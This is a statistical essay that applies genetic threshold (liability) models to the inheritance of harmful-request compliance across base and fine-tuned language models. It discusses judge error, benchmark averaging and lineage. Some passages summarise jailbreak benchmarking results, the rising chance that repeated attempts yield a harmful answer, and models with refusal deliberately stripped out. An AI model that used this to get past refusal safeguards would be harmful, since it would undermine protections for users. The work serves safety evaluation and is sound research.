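| A | 0.5% and 2% | 1.5 | −2.58 and −2.05 | 0.52* |
| B | 5% and 14% | 9 | −1.64 and −1.08 | 0.56 |
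| C | 35% and 58% | 23 | −0.39 and 0.20 | 0.59 |

*Calculated before rounding the probits.

In probits, the gaps within the three families are nearly equal, and family C accounts for 37% of the within-family variation, close to an even third. In percentages, it accounts for 86%, which could lead someone to conclude that further training easily changes its base model's behavior. By ratio, family A would look the most variable, because its rate quadruples while family C's less than doubles.

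The share of variance that lies between families is much less sensitive to the scale. To estimate it, one takes the variance of the three family averages, subtracts the part that differences between siblings would produce anyway, and divides by the total. The result is 0.84 in percentages and 0.88 in probits. The families are so far apart that both scales show clear clustering by ancestry. The two scales could agree less if the family averages were closer, but in this example the choice of scale matters mainly for claims about which family is fragile.

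These figures also show why the Dempster-Lerner correction does not suit measured rates. At the average rate of 19%, the correction factor is 0.48. Dividing 0.84 by 0.48 would mean that ancestry explains 175% of the variance in liability.

The three gaps are nearly equal when measured with the normal curve, but in log odds they are 1.40, 1.13 and 0.94, which makes family A the most variable. Visscher and Wray say that normal and logistic curves lead to almost the same inferences, but they were writing about diseases in populations. Their conclusion is less reassuring for comparisons of gaps at 0.5%, where the two curves have different tails. A researcher could test which scale is better by applying one fine-tuning recipe to many base models with different starting rates. The better scale would be the one on which the shift depends least on the starting rate.

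Assuming the wrong curve can also bias a heritability estimate. *Observed-scale vs liability-scale heritability* simulated yes-or-no outcomes in several ways, with the true heritability set at 0.5. When a liability threshold determined who had the trait, the estimate from tetrachoric correlations was close to 0.5. When liability instead determined how soon the trait tended to appear, with everyone at some risk and no threshold, the estimate was about half the true value.

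### Zeros, small samples and judges

A rate of exactly zero has no finite probit, as in the club-foot data. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) had the equivalent problem with log odds. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered more than 1,600 reworded prompts, and neither complied, even partly, with any request for executable malware, so the statistical model's estimate for that category was effectively minus infinity.

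Leaving out models with zero compliant answers biases the average compliance rate upward. If many models each have a true rate of 1% and answer 100 prompts, about 37% of them will show no compliance at all, and the average among the rest will be 1.6%. A common alternative is to add half a compliant answer and half a refusal to each model's results. Zero out of 100 then becomes a probit of −2.58 and zero out of 1,000 becomes −3.29, so the second model appears safer by 0.7 standard deviations only because its test was longer. A threshold model fitted to the counts themselves doesn't need this adjustment.

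An observed rate of 0% may also hide a real tendency. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests once each, without any jailbreak, and none of their three judges counted any answer as a success. When they then collected 100 answers to each request, their language-model judge found at least one success for half the requests. If every request had the same chance of success, a chance of 0.7% per answer would be enough to produce this result, and a single round of 50 answers would still contain no successes about 71% of the time. Judge errors could account for some of the increase, since the judge had 100 opportunities per request to make a mistake, but the researchers still found successes for about 42% of the requests when they read the answers informally.

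Small samples cause problems even when the count is above zero. If a model complies in 2 of 100 answers, the textbook confidence interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for small tests and recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited traditional ones. The Wilson interval, one of these traditional alternatives, runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. It is 6 points wide, compared with 19 points for a model that complies in 50 of 100 answers. In probits, however, the interval for the 2% rate is wider, at 1.07 compared with 0.49 for the 50% rate. To estimate liability equally precisely, a researcher needs about five times as many answers at a rate of 2% as at 50%, and about 15 times as many at 0.5%.

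Errors by the judge do the most damage where compliance is rare, because nearly all the answers are refusals and even a small share of mislabeled refusals can outnumber the real failures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard equation:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Sensitivity is the share of truly compliant answers that the judge labels as compliant, and specificity is the share of refusals that it labels as refusals. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, family A's rates of 0.5% and 2% would be measured as 2.4% and 3.8%. More than four fifths of the safer model's answers labeled as compliant would actually be refusals. The gap between the siblings would shrink from 0.52 to 0.19 probits, while family C's would only fall from 0.59 to 0.52, so the judge's errors would make family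 A look unusually stable.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends along with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge. The researcher estimates sensitivity and specificity from a set of answers with trusted labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same two values for every model can bias comparisons if the judge is more accurate on some models than on others. When the true rate is near 0%, even a small difference in specificity can distort the result. If specificity were 97% for the safer model in family A, the correction would turn its true rate of 0.5% into 1.6%. If it were 99%, the corrected rate would be negative. Converting these rates to probits magnifies the error, so for rare failures it may be worth having people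 check every answer that the judge flags.

### Which scale for which question

Between 20% and 80%, the choice of scale makes little difference. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves a rate by 4 points at 50% and by just under 3 points at 20% or 80%, but by only 0.3 points at 1%. Log odds are also almost a straight-line function of the percentage between 20% and 80%. In *Linear vs. Logistic Probability Models*, von Hippel (2015) recommends analysing probabilities directly in this range because people understand them better. In *In Defense of Logit*, Allison (2017) accepts that the two approaches nearly agree there, though he defends logistic regression in general.

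Percentages are the right scale for estimating how much harm to expect. Battey, Cox and Jackson (2019) argue in *On the linear in probability model for binary data* that effects on probabilities translate directly into numbers of cases. In their data on American college enrollment, replacing 1,000 women with 1,000 otherwise similar men would lower the expected number of students by 60 to 70. If each model in the invented families received a million harmful requests like those in the test, the riskier model in family A would give 15,000 more harmful answers than its sibling, and the riskier one in family C 230,000 more. The larger gap in family C is a real difference in the number of harmful answers, even though it is little evidence of how changeable the family is.

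The calculation changes for an attacker who needs only one harmful answer and can keep asking. If answers are independent and each is harmful with fixed probability p, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. After 100 attempts, that chance is 39% for the safer model in family A, 87% for its sibling, and nearly 100% for both models in family C. The gap between rates near 0% therefore matters most in this case. Percentages are still the right units, but they should measure the chance of failure over a series of attempts.

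The probit keeps rates in the same order, so models can be ranked on a single prompt without converting their rates to liabilities. When models are ranked by averages over several prompts, the conversion can change the order. For example, a model that complies with 0.1% of weapons requests and 50% of copyright requests has a higher average rate than a model at 10% and 35%, but a lower average liability.

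When models' rates are far apart, or close to 0% or 100%, liabilities may be better than percentages for comparing how much of a tendency the models inherit or how far training shifts it. Battey and colleagues prefer such hidden scales when the underlying quantity has a tangible meaning. Experiments on models' internals would have to show whether it does for refusal.

Some questions need both the liability scale and the percentage scale. Suppose a fine-tuning recipe has raised one model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 50% to 69.1%, and a developer wants to use it on another model that now complies with 2%. Adding the same number of percentage points gives 21%, and multiplying by the same ratio gives 2.8%. If the recipe shifts both models' liability equally, the new rate will be 6.0%, or 60,000 harmful answers per million such requests.

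## Writing a threshold model for a family of AI models

The predicted rate of 6.0% rests on the assumption that one recipe shifts the liability of two models equally, whatever their ancestry. Finding out how much of their liability comes from ancestry requires a statistical model of the whole family, with counterparts for Falconer's relatives, environment and individuals. Each has more than one reasonable counterpart, and the choice affects the heritability.

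### From shared genes to copied weights

Falconer divided by the coefficient of relationship because a parent passes on a random half of its genes. Notes from the University of Edinburgh, *Concordance rate and recurrence risk ratio*, give the general rule for the genetic covariance between two relatives:

covariance = R × V_A + k₂ × V_D.

As before, R is the coefficient of relationship and V_A is the additive genetic variance. V_D is the variance from interactions between a person's two copies of the same gene, and k₂ is the chance that the relatives share both copies. Full siblings share half of V_A and a quarter of V_D, while identical twins share all of V_A and V_D.

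Fine-tuning starts from all of the parent's weights, a fact that Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) use in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* to trace models' ancestry. Two models fine-tuned from one base therefore start out identical, which makes them more like identical twins raised apart than ordinary siblings. If nothing else makes them alike, the correlation between their liabilities equals the share of variance due to the base. Falconer doubled the correlation for siblings, who share about half their genes, but doing so here would turn a correlation of 0.6 into an impossible heritability of 120%.

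Formulas from animal breeding need the same care. *An 8-Year Breeding Program for Asian Seabass Lates calcarifer* multiplies the variance between fathers by four, because offspring that share only a father have a quarter of the additive variance in common. Nothing in fine-tuning corresponds to that factor. The estimate for language models is also closer to Falconer's "degree of genetic determination" than to his strict heritability, because a derived model receives the base model's weights together, along with the interactions among them.

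The comparison with twins is limited because fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while upbringing doesn't change a twin's genes. Ogawa and colleagues found that when a model's fit to its training examples improves, models fine-tuned from it keep the improvement. Training that counts as environment for one model is therefore part of what its descendants inherit.

For a single generation, the environment is everything that happens after the base model is copied: the training data, the recipe and the seed. To separate a company's influence from its base model's, researchers need to train several base models with several recipes each and give the recipe its own term in the equation.

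Distillation is harder to fit into a threshold model. A student that starts from one base model and imitates a teacher built on another inherits behavior from both its base and its teacher, and there is no rule like Falconer's one half for how much each contributes. Researchers would have to estimate both contributions from data.

### The equation

For a single answer from a derived model, the threshold model is

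liability = average + base-model effect + derived-model effect + prompt effect + base-model-by-prompt effect + sampling noise.

The model complies when the total exceeds zero. The base-model effect is how far a whole family is from the overall average, and the derived-model effect is how far one member is from its family. The prompt effect raises or lowers liability in every model. The base-model-by-prompt effect covers prompts to which a family is more or less vulnerable than the other terms predict. Ogawa and colleagues cite a finding that adversarial prompts optimised on a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised on unrelated models, which gives some reason to expect effects of this kind.

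Each effect comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance that the researcher estimates. Statisticians call such an equation a mixed model. De Villemereuil and colleagues show that, with normally distributed noise, it is exactly equivalent to the threshold model of genetics.

As written, the equation makes siblings differ by the same amount on every prompt. That is probably too strict, since fine-tuning on medical text might make a model refuse fewer prompts about drugs without changing its refusals on weapons. A derived-model-by-prompt effect allows for this, but estimating it requires several answers to each prompt, because with only one the effect can't be distinguished from sampling noise. De Villemereuil and colleagues had the same problem with their lambs, since each could be observed in only one first winter, and they fixed the corresponding variance at 1.

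With the extra term, the influence of the base model divides into two shares:

level share = V_base / (V_base + V_derived)

pattern share = V_base×prompt / (V_base×prompt + V_derived×prompt)

Each V is the variance of the effect named in its subscript. A high level share means a base's overall readiness to comply predicts that of its descendants. A high pattern share means descendants of the same base have weak spots on the same prompts. One can be high without the other. For example, if developers added very different amounts of safety training to the same few bases, the level share could be low even though the models in each family still shared their weak spots.

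### One answer, one prompt or one model

The individual is a person in a disease study, but with language models it can be a single answer, a model's behavior on one prompt, or a model's behavior across many prompts. In an invented example, variances of 0.4 for base models, 0.2 for derived models, 1.0 for prompts, 0.3 for base-by-prompt effects, 0.1 for derived-by-prompt effects and 1.0 for noise give four different heritabilities.

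| Individual | Variance due to base | Total variance | Share due to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to a random prompt | 0.7 | 3.0 | 23% |
| One answer to a fixed prompt | 0.7 | 2.0 | 35% |
| A model on one prompt, over many answers | 0.7 | 1.0 | 70% |
| A model over many prompts | 0.4 | 0.6 | 67% |

The share doubles from the second row to the third because averaging over many answers reduces the noise. The second row is the one to use for estimating whether a single reply will be harmful. For choosing a base model, the fourth row is more suitable, or the third if the concern is one particular attack.

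The first two rows differ in whether the total includes variance between prompts. Similarly, in the lamb data, the heritability of the underlying tendency was 0.152 when the total excluded variation due to sex, twin birth and mother's age, and 0.111 when it included them. Variation due to sex and twin birth is a property of the sheep population, but variation between prompts depends on which prompts researchers choose. Adding more varied prompts to a benchmark would lower the share in the first row without any change in the models, so that share is a poor basis for comparing studies.

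### The size of the noise

Liability has no natural unit. The Stata Press textbook chapter *Dichotomous or binary responses* shows that doubling both the standard deviation of the noise and every other term in the equation leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the noise variance by convention, at 1 in a probit model, where the noise is normal, and at π²/3 (about 3.29) in a logistic model.

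Effects are therefore larger in logistic units. In the chapter's data on 263 Canadian women, having a child at home lowered the underlying propensity to work by 1.58 in the logistic model and 0.97 in the probit model, although the two fitted curves almost coincide. The chapter calls it futile to look for the better curve without a huge sample. Researchers studying language models can get a huge sample by collecting thousands of answers to the same prompt.

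The level and pattern shares contain no noise term, so the convention hardly affects them. For a single answer to a fixed prompt, the share is

(V_base + V_base×prompt) / (V_base + V_derived + V_base×prompt + V_derived×prompt + V_noise),

and V_noise must match the fitted model. If the variances in the second row of the table came from a logistic model, they would be roughly 3.29 times as large. Adding 1 for the noise instead of 3.29 would then raise the share from 35% to about 54%.

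Some studies replace π²/3 with 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the outcome, to get an approximate share on the observed scale. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017) distinguish the two quantities in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*. In their simulated data on beetle colors, the share due to population was 19.5% with 1 / (p(1 − p)) and 22.6% with π²/3. The gap is small because both colors were common. At a compliance rate of 1%, 1 / (p(1 − p)) is 101, and using it would reduce the 35% in the example to about 2%. A published variance share for a rare behavior is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which quantity the researchers used.

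Fixing the noise also makes the unit of liability depend on the sampling settings. If raising the temperature only doubled the standard deviation of the noise, the variance between bases would fall from 0.4 to 0.1 in the new unit, even though the weights had not changed. The level share would still be 67%, so it is safer to compare across studies than the variances are.

### Item response theory as a threshold model

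Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to six safety benchmarks, partly to tell apart models whose raw scores are nearly perfect. They scored a safe answer as 1 and used the two-parameter logistic model:

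P(safe answer) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, θ is the model's latent safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is the prompt's discrimination. These a and b are unrelated to the a and b in Falconer's formula.

To turn this into a threshold model, let ε be random noise from the standard logistic distribution. By definition, ε falls below any value x with probability σ(x), so it falls below a(θ − b) exactly as often as the model answers safely. An unsafe answer then corresponds to ε above that value, which is the same as

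a(b − θ) + ε > 0.

The left-hand side is a liability with logistic noise. Spagliardi and colleagues count safety as success, so θ enters with a minus sign and safer models have lower liability. A higher b raises liability, since a difficult prompt is one on which even fairly safe models fail. The coding needs checking for each benchmark, because one of the six is a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology knowledge on which the correct answer counts as unsafe.

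The discrimination, a, determines how sharply a prompt separates models. For a prompt with b = 0, two models with θ of 1 and 2 comply 11.9% and 1.8% of the time if a is 2, and 37.8% and 26.9% of the time if a is 0.5. Dividing the liability by a gives b − θ + ε/a, so lower discrimination means more noise relative to the differences between models.

The mixed model above gives every prompt the same discrimination, an assumption that Spagliardi and colleagues reject for safety benchmarks because prompts vary so much in discrimination. But their equation treats all models as unrelated and describes each with a single number, so it can't represent weaknesses on particular prompts that related models share. To combine the two approaches, one could replace −θ in their equation with the sum of a base-model effect and a derived-model effect, and add a base-model-by-prompt effect.

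### Averaging over a benchmark

Published results are usually averages over a benchmark. Let η be a model's mean liability across the prompts and V the variance of its liability from prompt to prompt, both measured with a noise variance of 1. If prompt difficulty is normally distributed, then for a randomly chosen prompt the difficulty and the noise add up to a single normal variable with variance 1 + V. The average compliance rate is therefore

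Φ(η / √(1 + V)).

*A Geometric Perspective for Marginal R2* (2026) lists this expression as an exact result. *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) also finds that averaging a probit model over normal effects requires only a linear adjustment. The logistic model has no exact equivalent, and Nakagawa and colleagues compare several approximations.

Averaging over prompts keeps the probit form but makes the curve flatter. Suppose two models have mean liabilities of −2 and −1. On a benchmark of equally difficult prompts, their rates are 2.3% and 15.9%. On a benchmark where V is 3, √(1 + V) is 2 and the rates are 15.9% and 30.9%. The probits of these rates are −1 and −0.5, so the gap between the models looks half as large as on the first benchmark.

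Each benchmark thus has its own unit of liability, √(1 + V), so the same difference in liability looks smaller on benchmarks with more varied prompts. A fine-tuning effect of 0.5 probits on a benchmark with varied prompts may be the same change as an effect of 1 probit on a benchmark with uniform prompts. The level share doesn't depend on the unit, because changing the unit divides every model's liability by the same number.

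This only works if V is the same for all models. A model that refuses reliably on most topics but has large gaps on a few has a larger V than one that is equally cautious everywhere. If both have a mean liability of −2, the average rate is 15.9% for an uneven model with V = 3 and 2.3% for an even one with V = 0. The difference in expected harm is real, but it comes from the difference in V, since both models have the same average tendency. Fitting the mixed model to each prompt's results, with V allowed to differ between models, can separate these two causes in a way that benchmark averages cannot.

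### What one prompt cannot show

The compliance rate on one prompt depends only on the distance between average liability and the threshold, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. More noise can therefore raise a low rate, as can a higher average or a lower threshold. A wider spread of liability in a population can have the same effect.

Prompts of graded difficulty can distinguish a doubling of that standard deviation from the other two explanations. The next table shows three prompts with average liabilities of −2, −1 and 1 before fine-tuning.

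| Prompt | Before | Average rises by 1 | Noise doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom succeeds | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Sometimes succeeds | 15.9% | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| Usually succeeds | 84.1% | 97.7% | 69.1% |

The first prompt gives the same result whether the average has moved or the noise has grown. On the third, a moved average raises compliance, while added noise lowers it by pulling every rate towards 50%. The test assumes that fine-tuning leaves the spacing between the prompts unchanged. If fine-tuning loosened refusals on the first topic and tightened them on the third, the result could look like added noise. Such a coincidence would be less likely with a few dozen prompts than with three.

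Labels with more than two grades can also distinguish a change in noise from a change in average liability on a single prompt. A judge who separates refusals, partial answers and full compliance in effect applies two thresholds to one liability. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise halves the distance between the probits of the shares of responses above each threshold, whereas a change in the average shifts both probits equally. This works only if the judge's standards stay the same.

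Average liability and the threshold enter the equation only as a difference, so setting the threshold at zero is a convention. Compliance rates therefore cannot distinguish a rise in average liability from a threshold that dropped equally for every prompt. Saying that fine-tuning "lowered the threshold" describes the same data as saying it "raised liability", unless a measurement inside the model gives one of them a separate meaning.

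Unequal variances can also distort comparisons between groups of models. The Stata Press chapter warns that if members of some groups vary more than members of others and the fitted model ignores this, the estimated effects are wrong, however large the sample. Robust standard errors, a common safeguard, don't help because they only describe the uncertainty around the wrong value.

### More than two generations

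The equation covers one level of descent, but many released models are fine-tuned from models that were themselves fine-tuned. *Using the quantitative genetic threshold model for inferences between and within species* (Felsenstein, 2005) describes a threshold model from evolutionary biology that handles repeated descent. Each species has an average liability that changes at random along the branches of the evolutionary tree. The changes average zero, and their variance grows in proportion to the branch's length. When a lineage splits, the two new species start with the same average liability, which then changes independently in each.

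The covariance between two species is therefore the variance that accumulated before they separated. In the earlier example, base models have a variance of 0.4 and each round of fine-tuning adds 0.2, so a model three rounds from its base has a total variance of 1.0. Two such models that separated after the second round share 0.8 of that variance, so their correlation is 0.8. If they separated at the base, their correlation is 0.4. The two-level equation would treat both pairs as ordinary siblings.

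Felsenstein contrasted the threshold model with models in which a trait switches on or off with a fixed probability. In his model, a lineage that has just crossed the threshold is likely to cross back, and becomes less likely to do so as its liability moves further away. For language models, another round of fine-tuning could then easily restore refusal in a model that has only just started to comply, but would seldom do so in one whose liability is far above the threshold.

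Felsenstein's later paper, *A Comparative Method for Both Discrete and Continuous Characters* (2012), describes how little such data can show. A tree of 100 species provides only 99 independent comparisons, so even if researchers could observe liabilities directly, an estimated correlation between two traits would have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Observing only which side of the threshold each species is on makes the estimates less precise, because closely related species are usually on the same side. In his simulations with 100 species and true correlations of 0.54 and −0.51, the estimates showed little more than whether each correlation was positive or negative.

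Repeated sampling should recover part of the lost information, because the share of a species' members with the trait indicates how far the species' average lies from the threshold. Felsenstein proposed adding sampled individuals to the tree as short branches from their species, though he had not yet built the method. A language model's answers can serve as the individuals. Sampling more answers makes the estimate of each model's liability more precise, but it does not add independent lineages.

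Threshold models are easier to compute than they used to be. Felsenstein needed lengthy random simulation to fit his model. *Efficient recycled algorithms for quantitative trait models on phylogenies* (2015) replaced this with numerical integration and handled 839 plant species. The phytools blog's *Fitting and analyzing the threshold model in a phylogenetic comparative context* (2024) describes another method, which divides liability into small steps.

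Three of the threshold model's assumptions need attention before anyone applies it to AI. First, it assumes that branch lengths are known. Biologists usually take them from DNA, but for language models a researcher would have to choose a measure, such as the number of training steps or the distance the weights moved. Second, it assumes that changes average zero, which is unlikely if many developers fine-tune in the same direction, as Laufer and colleagues' findings on model descriptions suggest. The equation therefore needs a term for the common trend. Third, it assumes that the tree is correct, but ancestry on Hugging Face is self-reported. Ogawa and colleagues' method for reconstructing ancestry identified the right parent 74% of the time when they had the original training examples, compared with about 17% by chance in a tree of seven models.

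### Merged models

A merged model has at least two parents, so it doesn't fit on a tree. Animal pedigrees, however, include two parents for each offspring, and de Villemereuil and colleagues' methods use a pedigree to build covariances. In their simulations, an offspring's inherited value is the average of its parents' values plus a random amount whose variance is half the additive variance. The random amount represents chance in which genes the offspring receives.

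Merging has the average without the luck, since combining the same two sets of weights in the same proportions always gives the same model. For an equal merge of two models from one base, a first approximation is

liability of merge = average + base-model effect + half of each parent's derived-model effect + deviation.

This omits prompts and sampling noise, which enter as before. Averaging two models' weights does not necessarily average their liabilities, so the deviation term is needed. If the deviation is small and the parents' effects are independent, the variance of merges around their base is half that of ordinary fine-tuned models, or 0.1 instead of 0.2 in the running example. Falconer's one half therefore applies here too, but only to what the parents acquired after leaving the base.

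Two merges with no common parent would then have a correlation of 0.8, and two with one common parent 0.9, compared with 0.67 for ordinary siblings. A collection with many merges would therefore show a higher level share than one without merges, even if fine-tuned models kept as much of their base's liability in both collections.

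## Tests of the method when liability is not normal

Researchers cannot directly check whether relatives' liabilities to a disease are jointly normal, but they can test Falconer's formula by using a trait they can measure on a scale in place of liability. They choose a cut-off, record only which individuals lie beyond it, and apply the formula to those yes-or-no records. They then check the result against the original measurements.

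### Birth weights cut in two

In a master's thesis at McGill University, *An Empirical Simulation of Quasi-Continuous Inheritance Using Human Birthweight Data*, Trimble (1971) did this with 412,100 single births from 220,489 families in British Columbia. Siblings' weights correlated at about 0.45. Much of that correlation comes from sharing a mother; earlier work that Trimble cites attributed only 18% of the variance in birthweight to the baby's own genes. The thesis therefore tests the step from two incidences to a correlation, but not the step from that correlation to heritability.

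Trimble set 24 cut-offs, from about five standard deviations below the mean to five above. For cut-offs below the mean, babies lighter than the cut-off had the "trait", and for cut-offs above the mean, heavier babies did. The table shows a selection.

| Who has the trait | Share of all babies | Share of their siblings | Falconer's b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest babies | 1.0% | 6.6% | 0.31 |
| Lightest babies | 11.3% | 27.4% | 0.35 |
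| Lightest babies | 39.9% | 49.9% | 0.26 |
| Heaviest babies | 60.1% | 62.8% | 0.12 |
| Heaviest babies | 9.8% | 27.4% | 0.39 |
| Heaviest babies | 1.5% | 13.5% | 0.42 |
| Heaviest babies | 0.5% | 10.7% | 0.46 |

If the method worked perfectly, b would be close to 0.45 in every row. Trimble blamed the discrepancies on the distribution of birth weights, which has a tall peak and a long tail of very light babies, many of them born early. He tried four other scales, including logarithms, but none made the weights normally distributed. He concluded that these data did not allow a critical test of Falconer's formula, but that the formula was "very sensitive" to departures from normality. He doubted that the formula was of much use, since few biological measurements come closer to a normal curve than birth weight.

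That verdict is stronger than the evidence supports. Changing the scale moves no baby across a cut-off, so it doesn't change b or either incidence. Trimble could have made the scale nearly normal by ranking the babies by weight and giving each rank the matching value on a normal curve. Curnow and Smith call joint normality the "real assumption", and the drift in b suggests that it fails here. Very light babies seem to resemble their siblings less than very heavy ones do, perhaps because an early birth can make one baby light without affecting the others.

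Some of the error probably also comes from how Trimble counted relatives. The two middle rows describe the same cut from its two sides, close to the average, where unusual tails should matter least. With jointly normal weights and a correlation of 0.45, the formula would give 0.46 and 0.50, but Trimble got 0.26 and 0.12. The number of sibling pairs split by the cut should also be the same from either side, but his counts imply 55,789 from one and 49,278 from the other.

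Trimble's other standard of comparison, a set of regressions calculated from the weights themselves, is no more reliable. He writes that these differ from Falconer's b by 20% to 25% for rare traits above the mean. In his appendix, the gap is larger at the cut-off that 1.5% of babies exceeded, where the regression is 0.83 and b is 0.42. It is hard to see how siblings whose weights correlate at 0.45 could produce a regression of 0.83.

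The method did better in *Association of etiological factors across the extreme end and continuous variation*, a study of Swedish twins. The researchers cut women's scores on a questionnaire about disordered eating at several percentiles. Threshold models gave heritabilities between 0.64 and 0.70 at every cut, though the researchers left out the most extreme 1% because it contained too few cases. A separate method that uses the co-twins' actual scores gave 0.59 to 0.65, similar to the heritability in the full sample.

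Agreement between estimates is evidence that liability is normal only if they could have disagreed when it was not. In *Thinking positively*, a twin study of high intelligence, doubling the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations gave a heritability of 0.44, and a fitted threshold model gave 0.42. Both estimates come from the same tetrachoric correlations at a single cut-off, so they would have agreed whether or not liability was normal.

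Trimble also describes three tests that A. Campbell made of a related threshold model in a 1969 doctoral thesis. The model fitted well when Campbell treated a fingerprint ridge count of zero as a disease, and ridge counts are known to depend on many small genetic effects. It fitted badly for high cholesterol in 7,000 Japanese men, where the data suggested a single dominant gene. The fit was also poor for pyloric stenosis, and it varied between subsamples.

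### One gene or one exposure

The calculations below use invented examples to show how large the error can become when liability has one big discrete cause. They follow the standard twin design, which compares identical twins, who share all their genes, with non-identical twins, who share about half. Both kinds usually share a home, so subtracting the non-identical twins' correlation from the identical twins' correlation removes the effect of the home. Doubling the difference gives an estimate of heritability.

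Suppose 1% of people carry a dominant gene variant that raises liability by three standard deviations, and all other variation in liability is due to chance that relatives don't share. The threshold is placed so that half of the carriers and 0.135% of other people get the disease. Because carriers are rare, the variant accounts for only 8% of the variance in liability. But a patient's identical twin has a 39% risk and a non-identical twin a 20% risk, compared with 0.63% in the population. Under the normal model, risks this high require liability correlations of 0.83 for identical twins and 0.65 for non-identical twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 36%, more than four times the true value. The model would also attribute 47% of the variance to shared upbringing, which has no effect in this example.

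The 36% figure is meant to estimate the variation in liability across the whole population, and for that it is wrong. It is not absurd as a description of the patients, since nearly four fifths of them carry the variant.

A yes-or-no exposure can instead make the estimate too low. Suppose genes account for 20% of the variance in liability, individual luck for 50%, and an exposure that affects both twins in 1% of families, such as a household poison, for the remaining 30%. If the disease has an incidence of 2%, about half of all patients come from exposed families, where almost everyone falls ill. A patient's co-twin then has nearly the same risk whether identical (53%) or non-identical (51%), so the estimated heritability is about 2% instead of 20%.

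Larger samples would not correct either estimate. As a study grows, the observed risks approach their true values, but the formula converts those true values into the wrong heritability, so the confidence interval narrows around 36% or 2%. Checking the model's fit would not reveal the error either, because the model has enough free parameters to reproduce both twins' risks exactly.

Some splits in a population add little bias. One simulation in *Observed-scale vs liability-scale heritability* divided people into those at risk of a disease and those who could never get it. Tetrachoric correlations still recovered the true heritability of 0.5 with only slightly more bias than under a pure threshold, because being at risk itself worked like a threshold on liability. Bias becomes a problem when something other than liability causes the split.

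### The case for many small causes

Defenders of the model reply that big discrete causes are the exception. When many independent influences add up, their total tends toward a normal distribution, and Visscher and Wray say that about ten gene variants are enough, even if their effects are unequal. Falconer also allowed for cases with only a few genes, provided that their effects were small compared with the non-genetic variation. In his lecture slides, Yengo says the key condition is that the distribution has a single peak.

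The normal approximation is less reliable in the tails, where rare diseases lie. If ten equal causes are each present half the time, all ten occur together in about 0.1% of individuals, but the matching normal curve predicts about 0.2%. The two nearly agree for cut-offs that about 5% of individuals exceed. According to Trimble, Edwards warned in 1969 that the approximation is unlikely to be good for thresholds more than two standard deviations from the mean.

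The evidence from real diseases is fairly favorable. The University of Edinburgh notes describe a comparison of twelve complex diseases with a model in which the effects of many genes add up on the logistic scale. Only Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia clearly departed from it. The Alzheimer's result is unsurprising, since Visscher and Wray list dementia among the conditions with common variants of large effect. They count schizophrenia as a success for the polygenic model because larger samples kept revealing more of the small effects it predicts, with the number of associated sites in the genome rising from one in 2009 to more than 100 by 2014. This is good evidence for many small causes, but weaker evidence about the exact shape of the liability distribution.

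A good fit also doesn't rule out other explanations. A 1970 analysis that Trimble describes compared three models of many-cause inheritance on eight human traits. Four of the traits fitted none of the models. The other four, including club foot and pyloric stenosis, fitted Falconer's threshold model best but were also consistent with the other two. The researchers thought it might be practically impossible to infer the genetic basis of such traits from family data.

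### Collections that include deliberately altered models

Ordinary fine-tuned models plausibly meet the defenders' condition, because their developers choose different data, amounts of training and settings, and each choice may shift the tendency to refuse a little. This is an analogy with genetics, not a finding, and it would fail if one choice, such as whether to include any refusals in the training data, outweighed all the others.

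Some developers, however, deliberately remove refusal from existing models and release the results. That single decision affects liability as a major gene would, a case Falconer excluded, so a collection that includes both these models and others is a mixture of two populations.

In the next, invented example, the trait is whether a model complies with one harmful test prompt. Ordinary models comply 2% of the time, and altered models always comply. As explained earlier, b needs no doubling for models fine-tuned from the same base, so b is itself the estimated share of variance due to the base.

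| Collection | Incidence | Incidence among siblings of complying models | Falconer's b | True share due to base, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models only | 2.0% | 16.9% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 5% altered, spread evenly over bases | 6.9% | 10.8% | 0.13 | 50% |
| 5% altered, all from a tenth of the bases | 6.9% | 38.2% | 0.62 | 0% |

The first row shows the formula's usual slight underestimate. In the second row, most complying models have been altered, and their siblings are no more likely than average to comply, so the formula misses most of the real inheritance among the unaltered models. In the third row, unaltered models inherit nothing, but developers have altered half the descendants of a few popular bases. Compliance clusters in families because developers chose those bases, and the formula counts this clustering as inherited liability.

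A small number of altered models is enough to distort the estimate. If they make up 1% of the collection in the second row instead of 5%, b is 0.33. The estimate therefore depends on which models a researcher collects. Medicine has a similar problem. *Alzheimer disease is (sometimes) highly heritable*, a review of heritability estimates, notes that the right prevalence for the threshold model is hard to determine and that the choice of prevalence changes the estimate.

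### Checks an analyst can run

The simplest check is to convert each model's measured compliance rate to a probit and plot the distribution. Raw percentages are unsuitable because a single wide bell curve of liabilities can produce peaks near both 0% and 100%. A second peak in the probits suggests a separate group, but one heavily used base model with many similar descendants could also produce it. The analyst should check whether the models in that peak share a base model or a declared alteration.

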